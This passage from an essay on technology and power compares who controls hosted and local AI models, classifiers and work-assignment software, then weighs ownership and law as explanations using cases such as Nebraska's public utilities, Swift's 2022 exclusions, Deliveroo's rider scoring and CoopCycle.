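| Who holds the skill? | The user sets the purpose, and the model does much of the work | The same, with a less capable model | The device does one narrow task | People still speak and check the language, but do less typing | Workers may keep their craft but not decide the order of work |
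| Does it need a central authority? | To train it, yes. To run it, only because the supplier keeps the parameters private | Not to run it | No | No, but Te Hiku controls the data by choice | No, but the employer uses it as one |
| Who can stop it? | The supplier, for everyone | Each user, for one copy | The owner | Te Hiku | The employer |
| Is use optional? | Yes, unless an employer or office requires it | Usually | For the owner, but perhaps not for people it monitors | Yes | Only for workers who can afford to leave |
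| Does the user stand apart? | Partly, and the supplier may change the model in response to use | Partly, but the copy stays the same | Mostly | Mostly | Workers don't, because their ratings affect their next tasks |
| Whose labour goes unseen? | Writers, annotators, miners and chip workers | The same people | People who made the recordings, miners and chip workers | Miners and chip workers, but not the volunteers | Miners and chip workers, and customers who rate workers for free |

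The laptop model has an advantage on the fifth question. It can shift its user's opinions just as a hosted model can, but it doesn't change between sessions unless the user changes it. If a university publishes a bias test of the model, the result will still apply to the user's copy a year later, whereas a test of a hosted model may be out of date within a week.

The favorable answers about the classifier are all given from its owner's point of view. A board that detects mosquitoes by sound in a village could just as easily detect the word "union" in a staff room. It would still be small, cheap, offline and fully under its owner's control, and those qualities would make it useful for spying.

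For workers, the software that assigns work does worst of the five systems in the table, although it is technically one of the simplest. If people lost control because of scale and interdependence, the hosted chatbot should do worse. This is a serious problem for the distinction between tools and technologies, and it suggests that the loss of control may have another cause.

### The case for ownership and law

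The main rival explanation is that power depends on who owns a system, how much competition the owners face and what the law lets them do. O'Neill and colleagues take this view of AI. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who predicts that rich people will use AI to replace workers and says, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." They suggest turning the leading laboratories into non-profit bodies with collective ownership, or having governments develop AI jointly, as European countries did with particle physics at CERN. Zoellick and Bisht (2018) partly share this view in *It's not (all) about efficiency*, which gives the ownership of technologies its own matrix.

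O'Neill and colleagues offer arguments but no test cases. Separating the two explanations requires systems of similar size but different ownership, or small systems whose owners use them coercively.

Electricity in the American Midwest provides a pair of the first kind. In Nebraska, public bodies and cooperatives supply nearly all customers, and voters elect the boards of the largest utilities. In neighbouring Iowa, private companies supply most customers. The power stations, lines and engineering are much the same. A Nebraskan who dislikes a price increase can vote against the board members who approved it, while an Iowan must rely on a state regulator. Ownership therefore affects who makes the decisions. But both states have had cheaper power than the national average, so a regulated private company does not necessarily exploit its customers. Under either form of ownership, households lose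 power if the grid fails.

Size can also weaken collective ownership. In many American electricity cooperatives, fewer than a tenth of the members vote in board elections. Members of a village irrigation group can see whether a neighbour is taking too much water, but a member of a cooperative with 50,000 customers would have to read its accounts to check how it is run, and has little reason to do so for one vote.

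Swift, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, is a harder case for the ownership explanation. It is a cooperative owned by its member banks, and it connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories. In March 2022 it disconnected seven Russian banks, as the European Union required. The sanctions may well have been justified, but cooperative ownership did not prevent governments from using the network to exclude some of its users. Their power came from the law combined with interdependence, since so many other banks relied on the network that exclusion hurt.

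Cases in which small programs are used to coerce people support the ownership explanation. Until late 2020 the delivery company Deliveroo scored each of its riders in Italy on how reliably they turned up for shifts they had booked and how often they worked at busy times. Riders with the highest scores could book the next week's shifts at 11 a.m. on Monday. Others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., by which time the best shifts had often gone. A spreadsheet could have calculated the scores and assigned the booking times. A court in Bologna ruled that the system was discriminatory because riders who cancelled at short notice lost points whatever the reason, even if they were ill or on strike.

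CoopCycle, a federation of bicycle-delivery cooperatives that began in France, has software that does a similar job. Its members share the software under a licence that reserves commercial use for cooperatives, so the riders can vote on how to assign orders and whether to score anyone. Voting does not guarantee good pay or fair treatment of the minority, but no outside owner sets the rules, a difference that does not depend on the size of the program.

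Market power still limits what the cooperatives can achieve. Restaurants want a service with many customers, and customers want one with many restaurants, so a large platform attracts both. A rider may prefer the cooperative but get more orders through Deliveroo. The scoring formula was simple, but riders had to accept it because they needed access to a large marketplace.

Legislators can change the effect of such software without changing its size or owner. A 2024 EU directive requires a human being to decide whether to suspend or close a platform worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A platform can still use the same program to suggest a suspension, but a person has to take responsibility for the decision.

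Kimi K3 is a very large model that performs nearly as well as some of the leading hosted ones. Moonshot gave up the power to withdraw it from everyone when it published the parameters. Its remaining power over cloud companies comes from the licence, and therefore from contract and copyright law. The licence matters to ordinary users only because K3 is too big for a laptop, so they need a cloud company to run it. If it needed only 4 gigabytes, they could run it themselves.

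Size and ownership also affect each other, since few organisations can afford something as expensive as a leading chip factory. This is the strongest point against treating ownership as a separate explanation, but it applies much less to running a model than to making the chips. Meyers suggests replacing private cloud services with infrastructure that communities run themselves, and doing this for AI would not be unreasonably expensive.

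Suppose a thousand households bought a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at half a byte each. If it cost $300,000 and lasted five years, each household would pay $60 a year. At a constant 10 kilowatts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add about $13, and a part-time administrator paid $50,000 a year would add $50. The total would be about $123 a year, compared with $240 for a typical chatbot subscription. The server would slow down when many people used it at once, and its model would probably be less capable than the best hosted ones. The households could decide together what to log and when to change models, but they could choose only from models that developers had released.
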